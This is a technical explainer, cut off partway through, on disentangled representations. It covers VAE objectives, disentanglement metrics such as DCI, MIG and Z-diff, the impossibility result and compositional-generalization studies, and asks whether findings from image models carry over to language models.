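# Do Factor-Separation Findings from Image Models Hold for Language Models?

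## What it means for a model to separate factors, and how separation is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers. This list, a vector, is the network's representation of the input. Suppose the inputs are pictures of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Colour and shape vary across the pictures, and each is a factor. The representation may keep the two factors in separate parts, so that changing a circle's colour changes only some of the numbers, or it may spread both factors across all the numbers. Disentanglement is the degree to which different factors are in separate parts of a representation.

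Researchers developed the idea mostly on images, where they can generate pictures from factors they choose. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with Shape3D, a dataset of simple scenes with six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. Researchers hope that a model that separates factors can reuse what it learns about each one. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small green apple. The process that generates it can also generate small red apples and big green ones, and a classifier that relies on shape should handle all of them if the model stores shape separately from size and colour. Correctly handling new combinations of familiar factor values is called compositional generalization.

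Sentences have factors too, such as the tense of a verb, which can change while the subject stays the same, or the city a sentence names, which can be Paris or Lima. The question is whether the findings from image models hold for models that read text, above all those trained without images. The answer depends on how separation is defined and measured, and the field has no agreed standard for either. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) point out in *Enriching Disentanglement* that disentanglement has no universally accepted formal definition and that researchers usually treat it as a combination of several requirements.

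### Separate coordinates and separate directions

Let the representation of a coloured shape have just two coordinates. Write −1 for blue and +1 for red, −1 for circle and +1 for square, and plot the four objects:

```
   aligned with the axes              rotated by 45°

            2nd                             2nd
             |                               |
     BS      |      RS                      RS
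             |                               |
   ----------+---------- 1st      BS --------+-------- RC  1st
             |                               |
     BC      |      RC                      BC
             |                               |

   B = blue, R = red, C = circle, S = square
```

On the left, the first coordinate gives the colour and the second gives the shape. This is axis-aligned separation, the strict form of disentanglement, in which each coordinate tracks one factor.

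On the right, the same four points are rotated by 45 degrees about the centre. The blue circle is now at (0, −1.41) and the red square at (0, 1.41). They have the same first coordinate although they differ in both colour and shape, and neither coordinate tracks a single factor any more. Both factors can still be recovered. A change from blue to red always moves the point up and to the right, whatever the shape, and a change from circle to square always moves it up and to the left, whatever the colour. The sign of the sum of the two coordinates therefore gives the colour, and the sign of the second coordinate minus the first gives the shape. This is subspace separation, the looser form, in which each factor has its own direction or group of directions, which need not line up with the coordinates.

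The two plots are almost equivalent for a later layer of the same network, since one matrix multiplication turns either into the other, but they are very different for a person who wants to read or edit a single number. In some cases, no method could be expected to find the left-hand plot. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, recall a classical result from statistics that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, one can recover the factors only up to a rotation.

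Some factors do not fit on one coordinate. An angle stored as a single number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 even though the object has barely moved. Its sine and cosine change smoothly, but storing both takes two coordinates. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Measuring Disentanglement* to argue that requiring one coordinate per factor can be counterproductive. They add that a single dimension is also unlikely to describe facial expression or the phonetic content of speech.

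### The variational autoencoder and its objective

Much of the image research uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress inputs into a few noisy numbers and to rebuild the inputs from them. It has two halves. The encoder takes an input x and outputs, for each coordinate of the representation z, a mean and a spread. The model then draws z at random from the bell curves that these describe, and the decoder tries to reconstruct x from z. Nobody labels the factors. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as large as possible:

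```
E[ log p(x|z) ]  −  β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )
```

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the input x given z, and E is the average over draws of z from the encoder's distribution q(z|x).

The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input lies from a fixed reference distribution p(z), the prior. The usual prior is a standard bell curve in every coordinate, with mean 0 and spread 1, and all coordinates are independent. If the encoder gives a coordinate mean 0 and spread 1 for every input, that coordinate adds nothing to the penalty, but the decoder receives only noise from it. To pass on information, the encoder has to shift the mean or narrow the spread, and both raise the penalty. β sets the penalty's weight. With β = 1 the formula is the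 ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues proposed values above 1 and named the result the β-VAE.

Why should a higher price separate factors? Higgins and colleagues offer a hypothesis rather than a proof: a model short of capacity has to find the most efficient code, and if independent factors produced the data, a code with independent coordinates should match them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, made the argument more precise by splitting the penalty, averaged over the data, into three parts:

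- the information that the representation holds about which input it came from;
- the total correlation, which measures how strongly the coordinates depend on one another;
- the distance of each coordinate's own distribution from the prior.

"Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" attributes the β-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation. But raising β increases the penalty on all three parts of the KL term, including the information that the decoder needs, so reconstructions lose fine detail as β grows. The paper's own variant, the β-TCVAE, increases only the penalty on total correlation.

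Coordinates can be independent without being meaningful. Higgins and colleagues note that older methods such as principal component analysis also produce independent coordinates, but that these generally do not correspond to the factors behind the data. Measuring separation therefore requires a score that compares the coordinates with the true factors.

### Three ways to score separation

All the scores below require a set of inputs, the true value of every factor for each input, and the model's representation of each input. They also assume that the factors vary independently, which is often untrue of real data. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit photographs, in which colour and type of fruit are different ideas but are correlated, so a part of the representation that reflects one will also reflect the other.

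Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, known together as DCI. For each factor, they train a regressor, a model that predicts the factor's value from the whole representation, and record how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction. These contributions form a grid with one row per coordinate and one column per factor.

The disentanglement score is computed from the rows. The entries of each row are divided by their sum to give shares, and H is the entropy of those shares, scaled so that a perfectly even spread gives 1. The coordinate's score is 1 − H, which is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average in which coordinates that predict nothing have almost no weight. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, so a factor scores 1 if only one coordinate helps to predict it and 0 if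 all coordinates help equally. Informativeness measures how well the regressors predict the factors. Eastwood and Williams reported it as an error, so lower was better. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) reversed the scale, and 1 is now the best value. Other papers call the three properties modularity, compactness and explicitness.

Rotation can lower disentanglement and completeness without affecting informativeness. In the right-hand plot, the regressors for colour and shape each weight both coordinates equally, so disentanglement and completeness are 0 while informativeness is perfect. Eastwood and colleagues linearly mixed the seven true factor values behind photographs of a robot arm, giving every coordinate a nearly equal share of every factor. A neural network regressor predicted the factors perfectly (informativeness 1.0), but disentanglement was 0.13 and completeness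 was 0.22.

DCI scores also depend on the choice of regressor, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. Eastwood and Williams reported a disentanglement score for an ordinary VAE on pictures of a teapot of 0.67 with a linear regressor and 0.86 with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses gradient boosted trees instead. Carbonneau and colleagues found that pure noise scores above 0.3 with the linear version.

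The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, needs no regressor. Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each coordinate's score for a factor is their mutual information divided by the factor's entropy, so a score of 1 means the coordinate fully determines the factor's value. The gap for a factor is its highest score minus its second-highest, and the MIG is the average gap over all factors. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that each factor has one coordinate that is far more informative about it than any other. In the left-hand plot, the first coordinate determines the colour and the second gives no information about it, so the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. In the right-hand plot, each coordinate determines the colour of two of the four objects but not of the other two, so both coordinates score 0.5 and the gap is 0.

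Chen and colleagues intended to penalise rotated factors. They also intended to penalise a factor that occupies several coordinates, because they reasoned that one reliable coordinate makes the others unnecessary.

The Z-diff score, from the β-VAE paper, is the accuracy of a linear classifier at identifying which factor pairs of inputs have in common. The two inputs in each pair agree in one factor, such as colour, and are otherwise random. The classifier receives only the absolute difference between their two representations, averaged over many pairs that agree in the same factor. It is trained on many such averages for every factor. Guessing gives an accuracy of one divided by the number of factors, and a high score means that holding a factor fixed has a recognisable effect on the representation.

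That trace can extend over several coordinates. If the plot is rotated by 30 degrees instead of 45, pairs with the same colour differ on average by 0.50 in the first coordinate and 0.87 in the second, and pairs with the same shape show the reverse. The classifier can then easily tell them apart. The two averages are equal only at exactly 45 degrees, where the classifier has to guess. The values below come from applying the definitions to the four coloured shapes, with linear regressors for DCI. In the last row, each factor occupies two identical coordinates, four in all, and the regressors use both copies equally.

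| Arrangement | Z-diff | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the axes | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 30° | 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rotated by 45° | 50% (chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each factor copied into two coordinates | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Informativeness is perfect in all four rows. MIG is 0 for both the rotated plots and the copied factors, although the copies involve no mixing. Z-diff, by contrast, can be high even when factors are mixed. It was still perfect when Carbonneau and colleagues blended eight factors so that every coordinate held equal parts of two. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) also lists Z-diff among the metrics that penalise mixing only weakly.

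### A perfect representation with a score of 5.73

Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, ran a small test of this kind before they retrained image autoencoders on artificial sentences. Their toy data are sequences of four letters, A, B, C and D. Each letter is a factor with 20 possible values, A1 to A20 and so on. They trained no encoder. They built the representations by hand, drawing 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 to stand for the 20 values of a factor. In one version each factor has a single dimension of its own, which gives a representation of four numbers. In the other each factor has two dimensions of its own, which gives eight. Both are ideal, in that no dimension contains anything about more than one factor. They then computed six metrics, in per cent:

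| Metric | One dimension per factor | Two dimensions per factor |
|---|---|---|
| Z-diff | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity (Ridgeway and Mozer) | 100 | 100 |
| FactorVAE score (Kim and Mnih) | 100 | 100 |
| Mutual information gap | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| DCI | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| SAP (Kumar and colleagues) | 4.68 | 3.98 |

The mutual information gap collapses because it is defined as the difference in informativeness between the best and second-best dimensions for each factor. With two dimensions per factor, both are about equally informative, so the difference is close to zero. The remaining 5.73 probably comes from chance differences between the random numbers in the two dimensions.

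Even the score of 81.05 in the easier version is weak evidence about mixing. Zhang and colleagues estimate mutual information by dividing each dimension into 20 equal bins. Twenty random numbers rarely fall into 20 different bins, and the metric treats values in the same bin as identical. If the numbers fall at random, the expected score is about 81.5, very close to the reported 81.05.

SAP has a different weakness because it relies on a linear classifier to predict a factor's value from one dimension at a time. The score is the gap in accuracy between the two best dimensions. A linear classifier given a single number will struggle to tell 20 values apart, which probably explains why SAP stays below 5 for a perfect representation. The DCI result is harder to interpret. A random forest that assigns some importance to irrelevant dimensions would lower the score below 100. Also, the pseudocode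 that Zhang and colleagues print for disentanglement takes the entropy across dimensions for each factor, which Eastwood and Williams call completeness.

Carbonneau and colleagues independently found the same pattern. When they copied each of four factors into two dimensions, the mutual information gap was 0.0 and the Z-diff was 1.0. They got the same scores when they stored angles as sine and cosine. DCI with a random forest was more helpful, giving the copied factors 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness. Those scores correctly describe a representation that does not mix factors but uses more than one dimension for each.

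A low mutual information gap is thus weak evidence that a model has mixed its factors. The model may have rotated them or encoded each one in more than one coordinate. The problem also arises outside artificial cases. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by every metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of metrics ranked the models in roughly opposite order. Other measures do not depend on the axes. One is an R² score for additive factorization, which gives the share of the variation in a representation that a sum of one vector per factor value can account for.

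Work on text uses these scores too. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, lists Z-diff, the mutual information gap and modularity among its measures of disentanglement. The assumption that each factor has its own single coordinate may be especially problematic for language. Zhang and colleagues left meaning out of the list of factors for one of their artificial sentence datasets because isolating it might involve several dimensions, and researchers had not yet developed metrics for scoring groups of dimensions.

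## What was found in image models

Much of the early evidence comes from dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 small pictures of a white heart, oval or square on a black background. It contains every combination of 3 shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Higgins and colleagues created these pictures to test the β-VAE.

The β-VAE had ten coordinates and was trained without labels, with β set to 4. It reached a Z-diff score of 99.23%, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE with the same architecture. DC-IGN, which needs some supervision, scored 99.3%. Five of the β-VAE's coordinates held nearly all the information: one each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation, which roughly matched its sine and cosine. No coordinate represented shape alone, the one factor whose values have no natural order.

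A model can score well on Z-diff even if its coordinates mix factors, and principal component analysis of the raw pixels also scored 84.9%. The decoded images are more convincing evidence. When Higgins and colleagues varied one coordinate of the β-VAE and decoded the result, the shape moved, grew or turned while its other properties stayed roughly constant. In the ordinary VAE, nearly every coordinate affected at least two factors. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) reports a similar contrast on an even simpler dataset, images of a blurred spot that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates, while the β-VAE used two.

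In an earlier version of the work, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) assumed that the factors vary continuously and that the data sample them densely, and left discrete factors to future work. When they thinned out the factor values so that neighbouring pictures differed more, separation got worse. This matters for text because most factors in language are discrete. A verb, for example, is in the past or the present tense, with no steps in between.

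The 2016 paper also made an early claim of compositional generalization. The model trained on about 55% of the combinations. Its training images included small hearts and large squares, for example, but no small squares. On the missing combinations, the model with β = 4 still separated the factors well, and a model with β = 0 did significantly worse. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because setting β to 0 removes the penalty, so the baseline is not an ordinary VAE. The test also measured only how the encoder represented new combinations, not whether the decoder could draw them. Higgins and colleagues trained each model from ten random starting points, scored each of the ten three times, and reported only the upper half of the thirty scores. This hides the variation between runs, which later turned out to be large.

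### An impossibility proof and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be relied on to find the true factors from unlabelled data alone. A small example contains the main idea. Suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, generate a set of pictures, and that the values of each follow a standard bell curve. Now define two new quantities:

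```
a = (z₁ + z₂) / √2        b = (z₁ − z₂) / √2
```

The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curves as z₁ and z₂. Since a and b determine z₁ and z₂, a second generator could start from a and b and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learning method that receives only the pictures cannot determine which generator made them. Yet a representation with one coordinate for z₁ and one for z₂ is completely mixed with respect to a and b, because changing either a or b changes both coordinates.

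The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one remappings preserve the distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one, even if the distribution is not symmetric under rotation. For uniformly distributed factors, one such remapping stretches each factor into a bell curve, rotates them, and squeezes the results back into uniform distributions. Rotation alone, as in the bell-curve example, leaves each factor with its own direction and so preserves subspace separation, but the stretching and squeezing can destroy that too.

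The theorem rules out only a guarantee that a method will work on arbitrary data. A method can still succeed if its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, happen to suit the data, as they can on dSprites. The argument doesn't depend on pixels, so it applies to sentences too. But assumptions that suit smoothly moving shapes may not suit sentences, so success on shapes doesn't guarantee success on sentences.

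Locatello and colleagues then measured how reliable the existing methods were. They trained 12,600 models on seven image datasets, using six methods (including the β-VAE and β-TCVAE), six penalty strengths per method, and 50 random seeds for each setting. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten coordinates.

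No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed. For most methods, a stronger penalty made the coordinates less correlated when the model sampled them with noise, as intended, but unexpectedly made them more correlated in the noise-free averages that researchers use as the representation.

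Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to identify the runs that separate the factors well without using labels. They found no clear relationship between how well a run separated the factors and its reconstruction error, KL penalty or other quantities that need no labels. They also tested whether settings chosen on one dataset work on another. Settings chosen with the same score and dataset, but a different seed, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with a different dataset, and to 54.9% with a different dataset and a different score, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

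The study also cast doubt on whether separation makes learning easier. If it does, a classifier trained on a well-separated representation should need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues divided each classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and found that models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution because few of their models separated the factors well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the extended version from 2020, concludes only that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

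Comparing images with text therefore requires many training runs for each. If one autoencoder trained on sentences fails to separate tense from number, the cause may be an unlucky seed or a poor value of β. A single success may be just as unrepresentative.

### Why generalization may require separate factors

Recent work has moved from small VAEs to large pretrained image encoders. These encoders' representations have hundreds of coordinates, and researchers look for separate directions rather than one coordinate per factor. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that an encoder supports compositional generalization and ask what its representations must then look like.

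They treat the data as a grid of k factors with n values each, which gives nᵏ combinations. A fixed encoder turns every input into a vector of d numbers, and a linear classifier, the readout, predicts the value of each factor from that vector. The readout trains on some of the combinations and should work on all of them. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Divisibility.** For every combination, some region of the representation space leads the readout to predict exactly that combination.
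- **Transferability.** After training on any permitted subset of combinations, the readout classifies the whole grid correctly.
- **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to the same input.

Transferability already implies divisibility. Stability requires much more, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization. Without stability, perfect classification does not require the points to be arranged in an orderly way, because each point only has to fall somewhere inside the right region.

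Their main proposition covers factors with two values, 0 and 1. The readout trains by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is standard practice. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the grid, or all sets made of one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. With two factors, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. If the three requirements hold, the representation z of every combination c must satisfy two conditions:

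```
z(c) = u(1, c₁) + u(2, c₂) + … + u(k, cₖ)

u(i, 1) − u(i, 0)  is perpendicular to  u(j, 1) − u(j, 0)   whenever i ≠ j
```

Here u(i, cᵢ) is the vector for value cᵢ of factor i. The first condition, additive factorization, means that the vector for a red square is the vector for red plus the vector for square. The second condition is that the factors are orthogonal, so the step from blue to red is at right angles to the step from circle to square.

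When a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss is known to approach the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the classes at their closest points. The proof applies this to a training set with only one red object. That object must lie exactly on the margin, since its class has no other member. Any object can be the only one of its colour in some training set, and stability requires the classifier to be the same for all of these sets. Every red object therefore has the same colour score, whatever its shape, and every blue object has the opposite score.

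The weights of a max-margin classifier point along the shortest line between the two classes. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must connect two objects that differ only in colour. A change of colour therefore moves the representation by the same vector for every shape, so the representation is additive in colour and shape. A change of shape does not change the colour score, so it must move the representation at right angles to the colour direction. Conversely, additive, orthogonal factors are sufficient for compositional generalization in this setting.

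A further proposition shows that linear classifiers can identify every value of k factors in all combinations only if the representation has at least k dimensions. For example, three two-valued factors make eight combinations, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough. The number of values per factor does not affect this minimum, because parallel cuts can divide a single dimension into any number of slices. The encoders that Uselis and colleagues tested easily meet it, with 384 to 1,280 dimensions for the four to seven factors in each of the three main datasets. If each classifier must also give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch, the minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1), where n is the number of values per factor.

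Like the impossibility theorem, these propositions are not specific to images. They would also apply to a text encoder (a model, or part of one, that turns text into a representation) with a linear readout, if it met the same requirements. Experiments are needed to determine whether real encoders come close to the predicted arrangement, and the published tests on images provide figures for comparison.

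### Measuring additive factorization

Uselis and colleagues estimate the vector for each factor value by averaging. The vector for red is the average representation of all red objects, minus the average of all objects. They then add the vectors for each combination and check how closely the sum matches the actual representation:

```
             sum of squared distances from the additive prediction
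R²  =  1  −  ──────────────────────────────────────────────────────
             sum of squared distances from the overall mean
```

An R² of 1 means that the sums reproduce every representation exactly. Suppose an encoder with two dimensions places the four coloured shapes at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). The overall mean is (1.5, 1.5). Red objects average (3, 2), so the vector for red is (1.5, 0.5) and the vector for blue is its opposite. Squares average (2, 3), so the vector for square is (0.5, 1.5) and the vector for circle is its opposite. Adding the right pair of vectors to the mean gives these predictions:

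| Object | Actual position | Additive prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Red circle | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Red square | (4, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | | | 2 | 22 |

R² is therefore 1 − 2/22 = 0.91. The step from blue to red is (3, 1) and the step from circle to square is (1, 3), so the cosine of the angle between them is 6/10 = 0.6, where 0 would mean a right angle. If the red square were at (2, 2), the four points would form a square, R² would be 1 and the cosine would be 0.

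This arrangement fails the transferability requirement despite its high R² of 0.91. A max-margin colour classifier trained on every object except the red circle has only one red example, the red square at (4, 4). The nearest blue example is the blue square at (0, 2), so the boundary runs halfway between them, along the line 2x + y = 7. The red circle at (2, 0) falls on the blue side and is mislabelled. If the red square were at (2, 2), the boundary would be the line x = 1, and the classifier would label the red circle correctly.

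Small grids also inflate the measure. Four points placed at random would have an average R² of about 0.67, because the colour and shape averages can account for two thirds of the random variation. On a grid with 180,000 combinations, like the version of dSprites that Uselis and colleagues use, random points would have an average R² below 0.001.

For real encoders, the researchers adjust the representations in two ways before computing R². They first train probes, simple classifiers that each read one factor from the representation, and keep only the directions that the probes use. This removes information about anything other than the chosen factors. They then whiten the result, rescaling it so that the variance is equal in every direction, because otherwise one strong factor can dominate the score. In one of their constructed examples, the representation contains nothing about the second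 factor and still has an R² of 0.991, which whitening reduces to 0.564. Whitening can also raise the score, and would change the 0.91 in the table to 0.94. An R² from a text model is comparable with these figures only if researchers adjust its representations in the same way.

### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues applied the measure to more than twenty pretrained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with their captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The test images came from a coloured version of dSprites, MPI3D (a robot arm holding objects of different shapes and colours) and PUG-Animal (computer-rendered animals that vary in species, background, size and texture). As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on a CLIP-type encoder with random weights.

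| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| R² for additive factorization | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Similarity between directions of different factors | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The R² ranges overlap because the untrained baseline varies between datasets, but every pretrained model scored above the baseline on each dataset. Additive factorization is therefore real but partial, leaving about half of the variation unexplained. With so many combinations, chance alone would give an R² near zero, so an untrained network that reaches 0.42 must be passing on structure already in the pixels. A text model needs its own baseline, because an untrained network might preserve more or less of the structure in a sentence than in an image.

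The second row of the table gives the average absolute cosine between the directions of different factors, which Uselis and colleagues compute in the original space, without whitening. Directions that belong to the same factor had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.55. The low values between factors fit the prediction of orthogonality, but even random directions are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The factor directions in the trained encoders are much closer to orthogonal than those in the untrained one, though not as close as random directions would be.

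Most factors occupied few dimensions. Ordered factors, such as size and position, typically needed one or two dimensions, and at most four, to account for 95% of the variation between their values. Unordered factors, such as an animal's species, needed more. Uselis and colleagues suggest that these may consist of several simpler attributes. If so, city or profession names in text may also need many dimensions.

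### Does separation help a model generalize?

To test generalization, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on other combinations. Encoders with a higher R² had more accurate probes on all three datasets. The trend held for larger and smaller training sets, although it flattened where nearly every encoder was close to perfect accuracy. This agrees with the theory but does not show that additive structure causes generalization, because a larger or better-trained encoder could improve on both measures for some other reason. The two measures are also not fully independent, because R² covers only the directions that the probes use.

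In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) changed the representations inside working vision transformers, which split an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch at every layer. They fine-tuned the models to judge whether two objects in an image had the same shape and colour. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. Versions of CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out images.

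If colour has its own subspace, it should be possible to replace an object's colour without disturbing its shape. Lepori and colleagues searched for such subspaces with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation of the representation and selects some of the rotated coordinates. They then carried out interventions, changing part of a representation inside a running model and observing the output. For example, if an image contains two squares of different colours, the correct output is "different". The intervention replaces the colour part of one square's representation with the colour part of a representation from another image, so that the represented colours match. If the output changes to "same", the model uses that subspace for colour.

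These interventions worked for both colour and shape in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2. From about the fifth layer on, they did no better than chance, because processing had shifted from representing each object to comparing the two. A test on the wrong layer could therefore miss separation that exists elsewhere in the model. Other pretrained models showed the pattern less clearly.

Lepori and colleagues then fine-tuned six types of model on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. The models in which interventions succeeded more often were also more accurate on unseen combinations of shape and colour, and on new shapes and colours. This is again a correlation across few models, and it has many possible causes. They came closer to a causal test by training models from scratch with an added penalty, or loss, that pushed shape into one half of the representation and colour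 into the other. For comparison, they used a "pipeline" loss that pushed the model to process each object before comparing objects. They tested both losses on the same-different task and on a harder one, in which the model judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation.

| Task | Added loss | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
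| Same-different | Separation | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Same-different | Pipeline | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Comparing pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Comparing pairs | Separation | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Comparing pairs | Pipeline | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Comparing pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

In the simpler task, forcing the factors apart raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on unseen combinations and by 18 on familiar ones, so most of the benefit may come from learning the task better in general. The pipeline loss, which does not explicitly separate shape from colour, did better on unseen combinations. In the harder task, neither loss achieved much without the other. Separating the factors helped, but the later layers also had to use them properly.

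Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, isolated that problem by giving a network perfectly separated factors from the start. The network receives two numbers, x and y, and has to draw a single blurred spot at that position. Training leaves out all spots in a central region, so every x value and every y value still occurs, but certain pairs are missing.

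The network failed to draw the missing pairs. An earlier version of the paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, describes four ways of encoding the input, from a plain pair of numbers to a separate unit for each possible value. The network failed with all four, even though each kept x and y apart. It often drew several spots instead of one in the right place. Its output resembled training pictures with the right x overlaid on training pictures with the right y. Liang and colleagues examined the network layer by layer and found that x and y became increasingly mixed between the input and the picture.

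Either of two changes let the network learn to draw the missing combinations from relatively little data. One was to have the network start by turning each x value and each y value into its own picture-sized pattern, with a penalty that kept the patterns simple. The other was to train it on a carefully chosen set of pictures.

These results are compatible with the correlations in Uselis and colleagues and Lepori and colleagues, because the tasks differ. A probe reads one factor at a time from a finished representation. If the factors are additive and orthogonal, the others don't affect what it reads, so it works on new combinations. A network that generates an image has to combine the factors across the many layers between the separated input and the output. The early β-VAE test on missing combinations also covered only the reading of factors. Language models both read and generate text.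 Separate factors in a text model's representation would therefore be good evidence that a probe will work on new combinations, but much weaker evidence that the model will write about them correctly.

### The findings to test on text

The impossibility theorem and the propositions of Uselis and colleagues are mathematics, and they hold for any kind of data that meets their assumptions. The experimental findings are different, because they could depend on something particular to images:

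1. A VAE with a suitable penalty can learn axis-aligned separation without labels, at least on simple data with smoothly varying factors.
2. Random seeds and settings affect the result more than the choice of method does, and researchers have no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.
3. Large pretrained encoders show partial additive factorization, with an R² clearly above that of an untrained encoder.
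4. Different factors have nearly orthogonal directions, and most factors occupy only a few dimensions, though unordered factors need more.
5. Models use the separate subspaces, so an intervention on one factor can change the output while leaving the other factors intact.
6. Models with more separation tend to do better on new combinations of familiar factor values.
7. Separation alone does not ensure compositional generalization, because later layers can mix the factors again.

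## Image autoencoders retrained on artificial sentences

In August 2021, Zhang and colleagues published the most direct early test of whether the findings from image VAEs hold for text. They took VAEs developed for images, retrained them without labels on artificial sentences with known factors, and scored them with the six metrics they had tried on hand-built representations. To their knowledge, nobody had studied unsupervised disentanglement of text before. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because its models are small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one word at a time and which transformers have largely replaced. But the published figures are detailed enough to trace much of what went wrong.

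### Two artificial corpora

The simpler corpus, YNOC, contains sentences about people's jobs. The letters stand for its four factors: year, name, occupation and city. Zhang and colleagues combined 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities in every possible way and put each combination into three templates:

- in [year], [name] was a/an [occupation] in [city]
- in [year]'s [city], [name] was a/an [occupation]
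- [name] was a/an [occupation] in [city] in [year]

This gives 720,000 sentences, 60% of which were used for training. The template is in effect a fifth factor, but Zhang and colleagues did not score it.

In the other corpus, POS, the factors are parts of speech, and a factor's value is the word that fills it. Each part of speech has at most five words, such as the nouns dogs, cats, foxes, horses and tigers. The shortest sentences, such as "dogs want cats", consist of a noun, a verb and another noun. Optional adjectives, adverbs and prepositions bring the number of simple structures to 16, and joining two simple sentences with a conjunction adds 279 more. The corpus has about 2.9 million sentences, which follow the grammar but need not make sense.

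Every picture in dSprites has a shape, a size and a position, but a POS sentence may have no adverb, which leaves the adverb factor without a value. The noun factor has several values at once, because every sentence has at least two nouns and they must differ. Zhang and colleagues mention that one could treat the first and second nouns as separate factors, but did not do so.

### The models and their settings

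Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) introduced the architecture in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. The encoder is an LSTM, which keeps a vector of numbers as its memory and updates it after each word. The memory after the last word determines the mean and spread of every coordinate of the representation. The decoder is a second LSTM that starts with a memory computed from the representation and predicts the sentence one word at a time. During training, the decoder also receives the correct previous words, so it may already have the year and the name when it predicts the city.

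The networks were tiny. On YNOC, each word was a vector of 4 numbers, the LSTM's memory had 32, and the representation had 4 coordinates. On POS, the memory had 64 numbers and the representation 8 coordinates. Zhang and colleagues trained each of the following from five random starting points:

- a plain autoencoder, with neither noise nor a KL penalty, as a baseline;
- the ordinary VAE;
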